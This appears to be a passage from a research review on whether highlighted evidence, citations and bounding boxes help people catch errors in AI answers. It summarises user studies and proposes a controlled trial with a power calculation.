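The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, showing evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence score made people less accurate.

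*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

These results suggest that showing people evidence is safer than showing them an argument for the answer. The *HoT* result fits this, since its highlights are added to the model's own reasoning. A box without commentary is more like a retrieved passage, so it may be less likely to mislead than a box with an explanation. This is a guess for images, because people have to read a passage but can glance at a box and feel they have checked the answer.

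### How highlighting changes what people do

Highlighting reduces searching, most of which is wasted effort. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 tasks that AI agents carried out on the web. The agents visited an average of 5.18 pages per task, but only 2.20 of them contained evidence for the final answer. However, someone who goes straight to the highlighted box may miss evidence against the answer that they could have found by searching the whole page.

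In one example from *HoT*, a passage about an American football game mentions three fourth-quarter field goals by one player, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model answered that there were two and didn't highlight the 37-yard one, and users accepted the answer. Everything highlighted was true, so checking only the highlights would confirm the wrong total. The same could happen with a photograph if a model misses an object and boxes only the ones it counted.

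A citation can also make an answer seem more reliable, even if nobody looks at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations had no more effect than one.

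People moved the mouse over one of these citations to see its address in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Those who did tended to trust the answer less, but they may have looked because they already doubted it. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, so their results describe only people who had. A box drawn on the image needs no click, which may be an advantage over a numbered citation.

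In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open the documents behind an AI system's advice. Most named this evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who said they relied less on the system used the evidence more, so those who most need to check its advice may be the least likely to do so.

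### When support and faithfulness differ

A person checking a single statement needs a region that supports it, whether or not the model used that region. The passages in the study by Irons and colleagues came from a word search that included the model's answer, so they were a form of post-hoc grounding. They did not show how the model had reached its answer, but people who used them caught about as many errors as people with the full article.

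An unfaithful region can mislead someone who uses it to judge the system. If the model takes the ferry total from a sentence but draws a box around the bar in the chart, a tester may conclude that it can read charts and trust it on a page where the chart is the only source.

A faithful region that doesn't support the answer can expose a mistake. If the model reads the 2022 bar by accident and boxes it, a person who can see the year will reject the answer.

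The effect is less helpful when the answer is right. Suppose the model extrapolates the 2023 total from earlier years and boxes the bars for those years. Those bars don't confirm the 2023 total, so the person checking it must search the page or reject a right answer. No study seems to have varied support and faithfulness separately to see how people respond.

### Choosing what the interface shows

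An interface has to show the answer, but it can **leave out the system's verdict on that answer**, such as a "verified" tick, along with any confidence score or paragraph arguing that the region proves the answer right. Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence for this choice. In their study, the verdict clearly did harm when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but had no statistically clear effect on its own. The explanation and the score may therefore matter more than the tick. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. For a chart, the software could ask the person to read the boxed value before it reveals the model's answer.

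Interfaces should **show the box on the full page**, not just as a crop. In an example from *HANSEL*, a user asks an agent for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches the wrong place. A crop of the listing might look right, but *HANSEL* reopens the page with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position intact, so the user can notice the wrong location and correct it there.

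In a test with 14 people, highlighting the evidence significantly reduced the time they spent on tasks that they completed correctly. This result doesn't show whether they caught more errors. The software also missed about one in seven of the pages that contained evidence, so users still need a way to reach the other pages. Context matters most for counts, comparisons and summaries, where the decisive evidence may be outside the highlighted box.

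**The system should show regions that contradict the answer** when it can find them. If a table on the ferry page gives 402,000 and the chart gives 420,000, the person should see both. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lists supporting and contradicting excerpts for each claim and opens them in the source. Twenty people used it to revise AI answers about research papers. They opened an average of 4.5 papers per task, compared with 1.3 with existing tools, and an outside expert rated their revisions higher.

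The answers contained no planted errors, so the study measured engagement more than error detection. The interface also changed several things at once, and the contradicting excerpts were poor. In a sample that one of the researchers audited, only one of the eight excerpts labelled as contradictions was precise evidence of the right kind. Presenting two opposing arguments may not work either. When Jain and colleagues showed people one argument for the sentence and one against it, those people did no better than people with no help. Showing a second region without an argument remains untested.

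**A system should flag links that are probably weak**, for instance when the number of boxes doesn't match the stated count. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) collected 300 comparisons of a better and a worse response from 21 crowd workers. The workers chose the better response as more trustworthy in 84 cases. When they saw the same pairs with notes about the responses' quality, such as a warning that a response had no traceable source, the number rose to 165. Every note was true, but a real system will sometimes flag a good link or miss a bad one.

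People's preferences are a poor guide to how such flags should look. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company several designs for the same answer, which was about half false. People liked colour-coded phrases best and said the colours made the answer easier to check. They also trusted the system more than with the plain version, although the answer was the same. The study didn't measure whether anyone found more of the false statements. Until a study does, marking only the doubtful links seems safer than scoring every link, since people can treat a high score as a final judgement.

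### A trial that would settle the question for boxes

The trial should use photographs, charts and document pages, with answers and boxes from a current model. Each person would see the answer and the full image in one of three displays: with no box, with the model's box, or with a box of the same size around something irrelevant. The irrelevant box would test whether any mark makes people more likely to accept an answer, as random citations did.

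Half the answers should be wrong, so that there are enough errors to measure how often people catch them. Some errors should be visible inside the box, such as a misread label, and others only outside it, such as an uncounted object. Some right answers should have boxes that don't support them. Researchers should either set no time limit or report time-outs separately instead of counting them as rejections.

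The main result would be the share of wrong answers that people reject. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 judgements of wrong answers per display if the judgements are independent, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. But one person's judgements will be correlated, because some people are more careful than others. If each person judges ten wrong answers and the correlation is 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The study would then need about 68 people per display, or 204 for all three. Comparing errors inside and outside the box would need more people.

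A second part of the trial should include only one wrong answer in ten, because people may stop looking carefully when errors are rare. It should also bring the same people back for several sessions, because the benefit of seeing evidence wore off with practice in the fact-checking study.

If boxes make people miss more errors only outside the boxed areas, the interface needs to direct attention to the rest of the image. If irrelevant boxes also make people accept more wrong answers, people are trusting answers just because they come with a box, and more accurate boxes alone won't fix that.
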